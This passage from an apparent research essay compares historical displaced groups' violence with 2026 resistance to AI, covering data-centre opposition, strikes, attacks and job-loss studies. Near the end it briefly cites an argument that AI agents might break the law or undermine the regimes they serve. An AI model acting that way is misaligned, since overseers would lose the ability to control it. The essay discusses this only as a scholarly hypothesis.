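| Telephone operators, 1920–40 | One day in each city | Good for the young | Help finding work | Votes | High turnover | Strong | None |

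Fourteen of the twenty groups rioted, rebelled or backed a coup. Famous violent cases are overrepresented among the twenty, so that proportion is a poor guide to displaced groups in general.

### Speed of loss and other work

Sudden losses often came before violence. China's exam candidates lost their prospects in one announcement. Lancashire weavers endured falling pay for decades, then broke looms after a financial crash. But telephone operators did not riot, even though they lost their jobs on the day a city switched to dialling, and American slaveholders went to war before they had lost anything.

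Speed is also hard to measure. A mining industry may shrink over sixty years while each pit closes in a day, and a Highland family's eviction was sudden even though the Clearances lasted a century. Many sudden losses also happen during general slumps, so comparing them with slow losses partly means comparing bad economic times with good ones.

The evidence on access to other jobs is better because several comparisons involve similar people facing a similar loss. American farmers rioted during the Depression but left the land quietly after 1945. British miners accepted closures when other employers were hiring. Threshing machines caused less unrest near manufacturing towns, and the Grand Canal's decline caused less rebellion in counties with another trade route.

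Some groups don't fit this pattern. Older handloom weavers had almost no other work to move into, yet they mostly sent petitions. The samurai of Kagoshima still held local offices when they rebelled. The pattern may also have more than one cause. A trade may stay quiet because other jobs have drawn away its organisers, as Hirschman's argument implies. Prosperous places may have better-funded police and employers who can afford concessions, either of which could limit conflict.

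### Compensation, poor relief and spending cuts

Compensation was not consistently associated with peace in the individual cases. Groups that were paid stayed peaceful in the West Indies and the Pacific ports, but Kagoshima's samurai rebelled after an offer to replace their whole income, and British miners struck despite large redundancy payments. Brazilian slave owners got nothing and stayed quiet. Governments may pay most to the groups they fear most, in which case a generous offer can indicate a high risk of conflict as well as reduce that risk.

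From 1601 every English parish had to tax property to support its poor, who had a legal right to help. In *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?*, Greif and Iyigun (2013) compared how much 39 counties raised per head at six dates between 1685 and 1815 with how many food riots each had in the following years. In their main estimate, a county that raised about six shillings more per head each year (one standard deviation) had about half as many food riots.

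This result is fragile. Its margin of error is based on differences between only three regions, too few to be reliable. When Greif and Iyigun allowed for changes that affected all counties at once, the link was no longer statistically significant over the whole period. It reappeared when they left out the riots after 1815, with nearly 60 per cent fewer riots for the same difference in relief. Even then, the evidence was weak in one version of the test, though strong in others. Between 1816 and 1830, counties that raised more money for relief had more riots. However, officials may have raised extra money where they expected trouble, which would make relief look less effective than it was.

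Poor relief was associated with more protests over land and enclosure. Perhaps it could make up for a bad harvest but not for the loss of common land. Generous relief also did not prevent the Swing riots, which were worst in the south of England, where spending per head was high.

In *Social Organizations, Violence & Modern Growth* (2013), the same two economists argue that relief encouraged invention by making people less likely to react violently to labour-saving machines. They say continental relief was less reliable because it depended more on donations and the discretion of local officials. Their county study reports that England spent 7.5 times as much per head on relief as France in the 1780s. But neither paper tests whether relief reduced attacks on machines, and France, then close to revolution, differed from England in many other ways.

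Governments can also take support away, and larger spending cuts have coincided with more unrest. In *Austerity and anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth studied 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008, using New York Times articles to count riots, anti-government demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 of these events a year when spending was rising, 2.7 when governments cut spending by more than 3 per cent of national income, and about 4 when they cut it by 5 per cent or more. Tax rises made no clear difference to the number of events.

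These averages don't account for recessions, which can cause both cuts and protests. After adjusting for economic growth and other differences, Ponticelli and Voth found that an extra cut of 2.5 per cent of national income was associated with 0.16 more events per 10 million people, about a fifth of the average. They then tried to isolate cuts made for reasons unrelated to domestic conditions by predicting each country's cuts from its neighbours' cuts the year before. This gave an increase of 1.7 events, about ten times as large. Governments may avoid cuts when they expect unrest, which would make the first estimate too low, but such a large gap leaves the size of the effect very uncertain.

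Much of this unrest was not violent resistance, since demonstrations and general strikes made up 45 per cent of the events. The link with spending cuts was clear only in full democracies, but the estimate for other countries was too imprecise to rule out an equally strong link there.

Some people protested before they had lost anything. Italians protested in late 1994 against cuts planned for 1995, and the French protested in November and December 1995 after an austerity plan was announced. American slaveholders had also acted on what they expected to lose.

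### Recent loss of political power

American farmers and British miners fought even though they could vote, while most handloom weavers stayed peaceful without the vote. Groups seem more likely to take up arms when they lose political power than when they never had it. Samurai and American slaveholders rebelled as they lost control of governments they had once dominated, and Ulster's Unionists armed themselves after the House of Lords lost the veto that had protected them. Russian nobles are a partial exception, since they lost control of their serfs but gained new local offices through which they could shape the reform.

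Research on ethnic groups has tested this idea on far more cases. Conflict researchers call a group downgraded if its access to state power has recently fallen. For *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010) asked nearly 100 specialists which ethnic groups had a share of executive power in each year from 1946 to 2005. Executive power meant control of the presidency, the cabinet and senior posts in the administration and army. The dataset has 29,519 observations, each covering one group in one year. It includes 146 outbreaks of armed conflict with the government, using UCDP's threshold of at least 25 deaths in a year.

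Conflict broke out in the name of excluded groups in 0.66 per cent of observations, compared with 0.23 per cent for groups in power. The second figure includes groups that controlled the government and so, by definition, could not rebel against it. Without them, it is 0.33 per cent, half the rate for excluded groups.

Cederman and colleagues then estimated the separate influence of several conditions with a logit model:

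ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁ × excluded + *b*₂ × downgraded + other conditions

Here *p* is the probability that a conflict starts in a given year. "Excluded" is 1 for a group with no share of central power and 0 otherwise, while "downgraded" is 1 if the group lost status in the previous two years. The other conditions include the group's size, its earlier conflicts and the country's income and population. The estimate of *b*₂ was 1.64, so a recent loss of power multiplied the odds of conflict by about five (e^1.64). Cederman and colleagues reported a 5.3-fold increase in risk. Exclusion by itself roughly tripled the risk.

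The results were similar when the study compared groups within the same country, counted only conflicts with more than 1,000 deaths in a year, or replaced the two-year window with one of between one and five years. The study also found that democracies were no less prone to ethnic conflict than autocracies. Groups with regional self-government but no central power had a conflict rate of 0.24 per cent, slightly below that of groups sharing power in the capital. This low rate does not fit the American South or Satsuma, where control of local government gave people the means to fight. But people in both places feared that the central government would soon interfere with that control.

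Conflict was rare even among excluded groups. Their risk of 0.66 per cent a year amounts to about 6 per cent over a decade. The study can't prove that losing power caused the conflicts, because rulers may remove groups they already suspect of plotting. Cederman and colleagues recorded each group's status before any outbreak in the same year, so the loss of power came first, but rulers may still have acted on such suspicions.

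The bargaining theory predicts that groups fight before they lose power, while this dataset identifies groups after they have lost it. The two are compatible if a group that has just lost office still has its officers and organisation but expects to lose those as well. In Togo, for example, President Eyadéma had to accept power-sharing in 1991 after a long period of dominance, and he and his allies in the army launched a coup later that year. But anger at a loss of status would produce the same timing. Cederman and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not capture fear of future domination, which they think contributed to the war in Bosnia.

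### When lost income adds to lost power

Losing power may be more likely to lead to conflict when people also lose income. In *A Conditional Model of Local Income Shock and Civil Conflict*, Buhaug, Croicu and colleagues followed 485 ethnic groups in 116 countries from 1971 to 2013, leaving out groups at the centre of government. The data contained 160 outbreaks of conflict in 15,145 yearly observations. Few countries record income by ethnic group, so the study instead used drought on each group's cropland during the growing season. Drought is also useful because neither rebels nor governments cause it.

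Drought made no statistically significant difference to the risk of conflict for the average group or for groups that the government actively discriminated against, although discrimination itself more than doubled the risk. But a moderate drought nearly doubled the risk for groups that had been downgraded in the past ten years. Conflict began in 3.6 per cent of yearly observations of downgraded groups in at least moderate drought, compared with 0.8 per cent for other groups in similar droughts. Without a drought, the additional risk from downgrading was small and not statistically significant.

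Buhaug and colleagues suggest that people who remember better times are more willing to blame the government and already have political organisations. Officials may also deny them help. The Tuareg rebellion in Niger and Mali in the early 1990s followed droughts and, by one account, local governments' misuse of international relief money. The samurai also suffered two losses, as the government took their military role and then their stipends. American slaveholders are a clear exception, because they seceded when their wealth was at its peak.

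The finding needs some caution because recent downgrading and conflict are both uncommon, which leaves few events from which to estimate the combined effect. A simpler model that left out the combination scored better on one standard test, which penalises complicated models. The comparison with displaced workers is also imperfect, because a drought ends but a worker whose trade disappears may never recover the lost income.

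### Why evidence on ethnic groups carries over only partly to classes

Members of an ethnic group often share a language, a home region and kinship ties, which help them spread news, trust one another and put pressure on people who stay out of a fight. Members of an occupation may share little except their work, and they can leave the group by changing jobs, while a farmer who moves to a factory stays in the same ethnic group. The best-organised rebels in the table resembled ethnic groups in some of these ways, while telephone operators did not. The samurai were a hereditary class with loyalties to particular provinces, and slaveholders could appeal to white southerners who owned no slaves.

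The kind of loss also differs. A downgraded ethnic group has usually lost power to identifiable rivals in government, whereas a weaver may lose his living to thousands of distant competitors and have nobody obvious to fight. Because both datasets use UCDP's definition of conflict, they would leave out the Luddites, the Swing riots and the miners' strike. The datasets are therefore better evidence about landowners, samurai and slaveholders, who held power and could raise armies, than about workers.

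### Means of fighting and the strength of the state

A group's ability to fight better explains how far violence went than whether it began. Groups that fought wars had trained warriors or governments of their own, while farm labourers and weavers seldom went beyond rioting. Cederman and colleagues similarly found that larger excluded groups were more likely to fight. But organisation also helps a group bargain without violence, as the west-coast dockers did. The reasoning may also be circular, since historians often judge a group's fighting ability by what it did in a war.

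Weak states faced more serious revolts. China's government was losing control when the canal closed and when the exam candidates lost their route to office, and the United States had an army of only about 16,000 men in 1860. Strong states still had smaller outbreaks. Britain had troops to spare in 1812 and 1830, and the army kept machine-breaking from growing into a rebellion but didn't stop it from becoming widespread. The effect of state strength is hard to separate from that of other conditions, because wars, debts and famines weaken governments and make people desperate at the same time.

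A strong state can make promises of compensation more believable by enforcing agreements, but it can also break its own promises with less risk to itself, as Native nations found.

### Ranking the conditions

The conditions rank as follows by the strength of the evidence, which is different from the size of their effects:

1. A recent loss of political power has the best evidence for armed conflict. The finding comes from thousands of observations and survived many checks, and several of the historical elites fit it.
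2. A lack of other work has the best evidence for riots and strikes by workers. It rests on several comparisons of similar people, in different countries and industries, but each has its own weaknesses.
3. The ability to organise and fight clearly limits how far violence can go. It is a poor guide to whether a group will choose violence.
4. Compensation has mixed evidence. Poor relief probably reduced food riots for a time and spending cuts probably increased protest, but several groups fought after generous offers.
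5. A strong state seems to keep outbreaks small, but most of the evidence comes from single cases in which much else was happening.
6. The speed of the loss has the weakest evidence, because sudden losses occurred both with and without violence.

This order could change with better data. Even if each of the six conditions could take only two values, there would be 64 combinations, and the table has twenty cases. Comparing them can't show which condition mattered most, or whether two of them matter only together. Anyone filling in such a table also knows how each case ended, and may call a state weak because a revolt broke out. The cases weren't independent, either. English labourers had heard about the French revolution of 1830, and Scottish crofters copied Irish tenants. The largest gap is the unknown number of groups that declined without leaving much of a record.

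### Concessions and repression

Troops, militia or police acted against displaced groups that turned to violence in nearly all of the 22 better-documented episodes examined. About a third of the episodes brought the group some concession.

Seven groups gained something. The Nottinghamshire knitters won a brief pay rise, and the Lakota held the Black Hills by treaty for nine years. The other five gains lasted longer. English farm labourers kept some winter threshing work, workers around Rouen probably slowed the spread of machines, a few hundred Seminole stayed in Florida, Highland crofters won protection from eviction, and American farmers got price supports.

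In the other fifteen episodes, the group made no clear gain. These were the risings of the Yorkshire croppers, the Lancashire loom-breakers of 1826, the Lyon silk weavers in 1831 and 1834, and the Silesian weavers; the samurai revolts of 1874, 1876 and 1877; secession in the American South; the wars of the Ohio alliance and the Tasmanians; the English enclosure revolts of 1549 and 1607; the Ross-shire sheep drive of 1792; and the British miners' strike. Because these episodes are also famous ones, the share that ended in a clear gain, a third, is not a reliable estimate of how often violence brings a gain.

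Four of the seven successful groups had leverage besides violence. Crofters and American farmers had votes that politicians wanted, and employers still needed the knitters and farm labourers. Some peaceful groups with leverage did better than most of the violent ones. The dockers and the West Indian slave owners, for example, won compensation. Peaceful groups without leverage, such as the handloom weavers, often gained little.

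Sometimes the concession went to people other than the rioters. The electoral reform that Aidt and Franck link to the Swing riots did not give farm labourers the vote. In the 2011 version of *Austerity and anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth report that governments across modern Europe quickly reversed their fiscal policy when spending cuts led to unrest. Their finding covers peaceful protests as well as riots, and they did not measure how often governments responded with arrests or troops.

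Any count of violent episodes also misses concessions that governments make to avoid violence. In March 1914, for example, the British government offered to let Ulster's counties stay out of Irish self-government for six years, although Ulster's volunteers had not yet fought a battle.

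## Who is resisting AI so far, and by what means?

In 2026, people resisted AI by signing petitions, holding protests and delaying tens of billions of dollars' worth of construction, and a few attacked people and property. The twenty groups compared above had all lost something to an economic change, or expected to. The people resisting AI are more varied, and most were not protesting about lost work, so their actions may not be evidence of how displaced groups behave.

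### Data centres

The largest movement opposes data centres, the buildings where companies train and run AI models. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed between January and March 2026. That roughly matched the total for all of 2025. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reports 833 opposition groups, about twice as many as at the end of 2025.

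The pace then slowed. For April to June, TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports 45 projects worth $68 billion and 843 groups, only ten more than before. The 45 projects still amounted to more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in those months.

The totals probably overstate what opponents have stopped. They count projects that may only open late together with projects that officials rejected. A company that gives up one site can also build on another, as the Loughborough lace manufacturer did when he moved to Devon. More than 500,000 people signed an online petition against one project in Tennessee, but signers did not have to live nearby. Data Center Watch also gains from public interest in the conflict, because it belongs to a company, 10a Labs, and sells its full reports.

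Politicians of both parties have responded. State legislators filed more than 300 bills about data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and legislators in 14 states proposed a statewide moratorium. Maine came within one vote in its House of becoming the first state to impose a ban. By September, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), some state and local governments were restricting data centres before any developer had proposed one there.

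A poll in TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* suggests that the opposition extends beyond a few towns. But people who don't want a data centre nearby may not object to AI itself.

Residents object mainly to the electricity, water and land that data centres use. *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), by the Soufan Center, a security research group, also mentions noise and a lack of local jobs. The complaint about jobs is that data centres employ few people, not that AI has replaced anyone. People have raised similar objections abroad. Malaysians held their country's first protest at a data centre site in February 2026, and opponents in the Spanish region of Aragon have gone to court.

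These residents have leverage because developers usually need approval from local officials, who have to win elections. People whose jobs are at risk have no comparable power, because local officials don't vote on whether a bank may hire fewer analysts. This may be one reason opposition to AI has concentrated on buildings.

### Strikes and contracts

Some workers have bargained over AI. About 11,500 American film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023, and actors struck for 118. Pay was a major issue, but the unions also wanted limits on AI. The writers' contract prevents studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and the actors won the right to consent to digital copies of themselves and be paid for them. Video-game performers then struck for more than ten months in 2024 and 2025, mainly over AI copies of their voices and movements.

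All of these unions accepted AI on terms that protected their members, as the west-coast dockers did with a new technology in 1960. They acted before studios had replaced many people, while a strike could still stop production. This fits the prediction that groups fight while they are strong, although these unions did so without violence. Few other workers could copy them, since only about 6 per cent of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union.

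### Attacks and threats

On 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Four days later a man allegedly firebombed the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and then threatened people at the company's headquarters.

The two attackers seem to have had different motives. The note in Indianapolis concerned a local building project. The man accused of attacking Altman's home had written that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. He had joined a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, according to The Soufan Center. That group and many others critical of AI distanced themselves from the attack.

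The Soufan Center also surveyed hostile posts about AI on social media and found a small but growing number that were violent. Most of the violent posts threatened data centres, but some of the most threatening language was about local decisions on where to build them. Local officials often faced abusive campaigns. Few people who post threats act on them, and the growth is hard to judge because the Soufan Center gives no totals.

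About ten people broke windows and painted graffiti at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, on the night of 15 September 2026. Global News' *10 people suspected of vandalism at AI institute in Montreal* (2026) notes that an AI summit was about to open in the city. The Canadian Press' *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026) reports one arrest. Wilkins' *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (2026) adds that vandals damaged an AI company's building nearby and that police released the arrested person without conditions. The word "ransack" overstates what the police described.

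Maari (2026), in *On vit dans une dystopie*, interviewed protesters outside the summit the next day. They objected to a planned data centre in Sherbrooke, to surveillance and automated targeting in war, and to the risks of advanced AI. Nobody in the article mentions having lost a job.

Europe has had more sabotage, mostly by anarchists. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes arson at the construction site of an AI data centre near Paris in November 2025 and an attack in Berlin at the start of 2026 that left 45,000 homes without power. Anarchist groups claimed both attacks. The French group accused the data centre's owner of complicity in mass surveillance and war, while the Berlin group said it was protecting the environment from fossil fuels and AI's demand for power. The Berlin group has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011, so it was militant long before AI became a common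 grievance and later added AI to its targets.

### How much a few attacks can show

Lubrano thinks these attackers are converging on similar targets without coordinating their attacks. He also notes that there is no comprehensive database of anti-technology violence, because researchers have classified many attacks as anarchist, environmentalist or far-right. An apparent increase in attacks may therefore partly reflect closer attention. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* also cautions that the two American attacks in April do not prove there is a unified movement.

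In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, McCabe (2026) considers the risk by looking at anti-AI violence so far and at how earlier terrorist causes emerged. Jensen and Cooter (2025), in *Correctly Assessing U.S. Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence*, argued that the analysis in an earlier CSIS study of left-wing terrorism, by McCabe and Daniel Byman, was badly flawed. Cooter told LAist that five incidents were too few to support a claim about a major increase. The same caution about reading too much into a few cases applies to attacks over AI.

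If attacks occur independently, two in a month are statistically compatible with a long-run average anywhere from one every four months to seven a month. The true uncertainty is greater, since one attack may inspire another and April 2026 attracted attention precisely because it had two.

Attackers are also a tiny fraction of the people who have a grievance. In *Beyond Misuse*, an article in West Point's journal *CTC Sentinel*, Veilleux-Lepage (2026) estimates that hundreds of millions of people have the kinds of economic anxiety, frustration with institutions or personal harm that could turn them against AI, but he counts "less than a handful" of alleged attackers. He argues that such grievances are necessary for this violence but not sufficient, and says he is offering categories for future research, not a test or a forecast. Widely shared grievances can't by themselves explain why only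 those few people acted.

### Are the resisters people who lost work?

The main complaints come from different groups, who have mostly used different methods.

| Main complaint | Who has acted on it | What they have done | Evidence that they lost work to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local costs | Residents near planned data centres | Petitions, protests and legal challenges; one shooting | Little |
| Fear of extinction | Campaigners, and one man accused of an attack | Protests; one firebombing | None reported |
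| Anger at companies, surveillance and war | Protesters and anarchist groups | Demonstrations, vandalism and arson | None reported |
| Loss of work | Writers and performers | Strikes and contracts | Most feared a future loss |

A person can have several of these complaints at once, and the one they state may not be the one that matters most to them. A resident who fears for her job may talk about water at a planning meeting, because officials can refuse a project over its water supply but not over AI's effect on jobs. Job fears are common online. The Soufan Center (2025) found that calls to destroy data centres before they destroyed people's livelihoods were among the most frequent themes in posts opposing them. It suggested that the perceived effect of AI on jobs might matter more than the actual effect.

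Opinion polls offer only indirect evidence about motives. Veilleux-Lepage cites an NBC poll from March 2026 that measured net favourability, the percentage who view AI favourably minus the percentage who view it unfavourably. It was +2 among men over 50, −44 among adults under 35 and −41 among women under 50. He thinks opinion closely follows people's risk of losing work, which is plausible because older men have fewer working years left to lose. But young people may also dislike AI for its effects on education, art or the climate, and a comparison by age and sex can't separate these reasons.

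Veilleux-Lepage also suggests why anger about work might lead to attacks on people who did not take anyone's job. He describes an "accountability gap", in which AI contributes to a harmful decision but nobody can identify the person responsible. People then blame whoever is visible, such as a famous executive or the councillor who approved a data centre. As executives improve their security, he expects attackers to turn to local officials, who have little protection. The Indianapolis shooting fits this idea, but it could also be explained more simply as an opponent of a data centre attacking a politician who supported it.

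The gap may also be narrower for jobs than he suggests. A company that dismisses its translators and buys translation software has made an identifiable decision, much as a Nottinghamshire employer did when he brought in wide frames. The Luddites targeted such employers. But no attacker in the American, Canadian and European cases described here is known to have targeted an employer for replacing staff with AI.

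These attacks are therefore weak evidence about the acceptance claim, which concerns groups that have lost their livelihoods. They show that AI can provoke violence, but not that displaced workers are becoming violent. The lack of attacks by displaced workers is equally weak evidence that they would accept their displacement, since there may not yet be many workers who have lost their livelihoods to AI and know that AI was the cause.

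### The workers nobody hired

A study published in November 2026 helps to explain why such people are hard to find. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that actual white-collar employment was about 31.9 million, which puts the shortfall at between 4 and 5 per cent. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

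The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring, not layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. In the economy as a whole, that share hardly changed. This is what one would expect if AI were doing the routine work that companies used to give to beginners.

But the study does not establish that AI caused the shortfall. The researchers say higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The size of the shortfall also depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its old rate. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US's partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation. It is not obvious which result they would prefer.

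*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) instead compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people used Anthropic's model Claude to identify the occupations where AI use was highest. After 2023, real wage growth in those occupations fell by 6.7 per cent compared with the others, but employment did not detectably change. The effect on wages was largest among low-paid workers and not significant among the highest earners. Edlich and Slok work for the investment company Apollo. Their data end in 2025, so they would miss any later fall in hiring. If both studies are right, AI's early losers include graduates who can't find a first job and service workers whose pay grows more slowly, and neither group has suffered anything as visible as a factory closure.

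People who were never hired are hard to organise. They have no employer to strike against, no colleagues and usually no union. A rejected applicant seldom knows whether the company chose someone else, cut its budget or gave the work to AI. A graduate sending out a hundred applications has no equivalent of the list of threatened pits and the strike date that British miners had in 1984. Existing employees may even benefit, as registered west-coast dockers did, if their employer shrinks by hiring fewer beginners rather than laying off staff.

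Graduates who lose the careers they expected may not stay quiet. When China abolished its civil service exams in 1905, the candidates also lost expected careers rather than jobs, and some of them became revolutionaries. But they all knew what they had lost, when, and who was responsible. Graduates today can find one another online within hours, which the candidates could not do. They can also vote, which takes much less effort and risk than a revolt.

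### Security measures and lawful critics

Governments and companies have reasons to protect possible targets. The FBI has promised to prosecute attackers aggressively, and AI companies are hiring counter-terrorism experts, according to AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change*, which summarises reporting by the Guardian. But possible attackers are hard to identify because violent and lawful opponents often make the same complaints. The man accused of attacking Altman's home had taken part in the online discussions of a campaign that rejects violence, so police who searched for similar opinions would find thousands of harmless people.

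Lubrano and Veilleux-Lepage warn against treating critics of AI as potential terrorists. They argue that surveillance and repression would seem to confirm what extremists say about technology and the state, and persuade some people that lawful protest is pointless. Lubrano also criticises the United States government's counter-terrorism strategy for making far-left terrorism a top priority. He thinks this label would lead investigators to overlook attackers from the far right and those with no clear ideology.

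Some critics of AI have clashed with the police. Wilkins reports that US police have arrested scores of people who protested or defied officials at local meetings about data centres. A photojournalist who covered the protest in Montreal told Maari that police had pepper-sprayed and beaten him even though he had identified himself as a journalist. His account is an allegation, and some of the arrests may have been justified, so these reports don't show a campaign to silence critics.

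The argument that repression breeds violence depends on whether people still have a lawful way to win. Opponents of data centres often do, and have used it to block or delay projects. Veilleux-Lepage thinks lawful opposition is harder at higher levels of government, where AI companies have lobbied to limit regulation. OpenAI, for example, joined a campaign for a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws. If he is right, violence should be more likely where a state or national government overrules a local vote against a data centre than where the vote stands.

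## Would the same conditions hold if AI displaced most people?

Nobody can yet observe how a large group displaced by AI behaves, so forecasts mix evidence, inference and speculation, which differ greatly in strength. Evidence is what researchers have measured, such as the link between threshing machines and riots. Inference applies a measured pattern to AI, assuming people will react as they did before. Speculation is about things that do not exist yet, such as an army that needs hardly any soldiers.

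### Fewer jobs to move to

Of the possible causes of riots and strikes by workers, a lack of other work had the best evidence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to decide which sum to do, and AI can increasingly decide that too. If they are right, a displaced accountant would be in the same position as the older handloom weavers, whom the factories would not hire. The accountant's children would be worse off than the weavers' children, whom the factories did hire.

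*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the opposing view, whose supporters expect job losses to stay tolerable because people will retrain or do their old jobs better with AI. Some add that even mass automation would cause so much growth that new kinds of work would appear. They argue mostly by analogy with earlier automation, and the experience of American farm workers after 1945 supports their case. But those workers moved to factories and offices that needed people. The analogy holds only if people can still do some work that machines can't do more cheaply, and we can't tell from the historical record whether that will be true.

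*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that AI could replace workers much faster than earlier machines did, and that retraining may not keep up. Speed had the weakest link with violence in the historical cases. With AI, it would matter mainly because displaced workers could run out of other jobs to move to. For example, a two-year retraining course is useless if AI can do the new job before the course ends.

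The scale would also be new, since none of the twenty historical cases involved most of a modern country's voters. A majority could outvote everyone else, which the weavers never could. But Mancur Olson's argument about free-riding implies that a very large group is harder to organise than a small one. People who lost jobs, people who never got one and people whose pay stopped rising may not think of themselves as one group. Without a precedent, it is unclear whether the group's size would help or hinder it.

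### Surplus elites

Peter Turchin, who uses historical data to study why states break down, thinks that the education of the people who lose out matters more than their number. An essay on his website starts with horses, which had no power to resist when engines reduced their number in the United States from 21 million to 3 million between 1900 and 1960. American men without college degrees have more power than horses, but they have mostly responded to stagnant wages by voting for populists. Turchin argues that discontented masses do not make a revolution unless they are organised by "counter-elites", ambitious and educated people who failed to get the positions they trained for. He calls a surplus of such people elite overproduction, and expects AI to increase it by threatening the jobs of workers with advanced degrees.

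Turchin worries most about lawyers, a profession that included Robespierre, Lenin and Castro. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. About a quarter of the starting salaries that law graduates reported were near $190,000 and about half were near $60,000, with almost none in between. Many graduates owed $160,000 or more. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 per cent of legal work. He expects a destabilising shock lasting perhaps a decade, and writes that societies with such a surplus have usually ended in revolution, civil war or both.

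The essay's forecast goes further than its evidence supports. Its list of revolutionary lawyers leaves out the far larger number of disappointed lawyers who never revolted, and the number of American lawyers per person more than doubled without a revolution. Bai and Jia's study of China's abolished exams is better evidence for Turchin's argument, although very few of the disappointed candidates are known to have become revolutionaries.

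One reader of the essay objected that the United States has too few young people for a serious upheaval. Turchin agreed that the most volatile age group has been shrinking since the late 2010s, but he does not consider age the main cause of instability. The reader also saw no revolutionary story about a better future, and quoted the sociologist Jack Goldstone, whose 1991 book Turchin cites on past revolutions. Goldstone later wrote that he had understated the role of ideology. In his revised view, people in distress grumble separately unless they share a story in which their rulers are unjust and change is possible. Opponents of AI currently tell several stories, about jobs, extinction, surveillance and water, but none unites them all.

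Jedlička also expects skilled professionals to organise better than earlier displaced workers, but their leverage also depends on how much employers need their work. American screenwriters could stop production in 2023 because studios still needed them. The better AI becomes at legal work, the less a law firm loses when its junior lawyers strike.

### Reasons people might not fight

Several conditions that made the decline of British landowners peaceful could recur. Kulveit and colleagues think rapid growth might hide people's loss of influence. They also sketch a simplified model in which wages rise for much of the transition, then collapse before AI has automated every task. If that happened, people would have the least reason to protest while wages were rising, which is when a strike could do the most harm. Bargaining theory predicts that a declining group fights while it is still strong,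 but only if it sees the decline coming.

Comfort might not be enough. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120 per cent of it. A third valued work mainly for its own sake, and this share varied little with income. Workers who cared most about status asked for the least money to leave, a median of 60 per cent of salary, but 55 per cent said they would go on to other formal work, such as starting a business. If Turchin's would-be elites resemble them, a government could pay them to leave their jobs, but many would probably look for other work.

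Jacobs also found that people who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more likely to call politics "rigged". This link was stronger among people who valued work for more than its pay. However, pessimists may expect the worst of both AI and politics. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey. The survey is reasonable evidence that some people would still be aggrieved if they were compensated with money, but it measured only attitudes, so it is no evidence that they would turn violent.

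There may also be no clear moment when people lose their place to AI, as with graduates whom nobody hired. Many people also gain from using AI, and Matthew Barnett argued that aristocrats were passive because they too gained from the change that displaced them. An employee who does twice the work with AI may keep her job this year while showing her employer that half the staff would be enough. Kulveit and colleagues add that refusing to use AI becomes harder as everyone else adopts it, and that some people already describe AI models as close friends.

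The lack of a visible rival class is a weaker reason to expect peace. Kulveit and colleagues stress that nobody has to plan the process, so there may be no equivalent of the mill owner to blame. But Jedlička argues that people act on their own interpretation of events, as when depositors ruin a sound bank because they believe it is failing. In his view, whom the public blames for a layoff matters more than whether AI caused it. The owners of AI companies are few, rich and famous, so angry people could easily see them as the rival class.

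### Losing the means to resist

People might want to resist but no longer be able to. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on Charles Tilly's work, argue that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Soldiers can also limit a government by refusing orders. Brazilian officers did not want their men to hunt fugitives from slavery, and British officers at the Curragh would not march on Ulster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that loyal AI could run a dictator's administration and army, so the dictator would no longer need human supporters to prevent an uprising.

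Peace under such an army would not show that people consented, since they would have almost no chance of winning a revolt. This is speculation, and *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because AI agents do not fear punishment or feel loyalty and so may break the law or undermine the regime, and because automation leaves more citizens redundant and disaffected. The two works differ mainly over whether rulers could control their AI. If rulers could not, ordinary people would not necessarily benefit, because perhaps nobody could control it.

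### The comparison with oil states

Governments funded by oil are a partial test, because they too can manage without taxing most of their citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, directly compares them to states that would be funded by taxes from AI. Saudi citizens have little political power but are not generally poor, contrary to the paper's claim that most Saudis live in abject poverty, so Saudi Arabia is a closer match for relative loss than for absolute loss.

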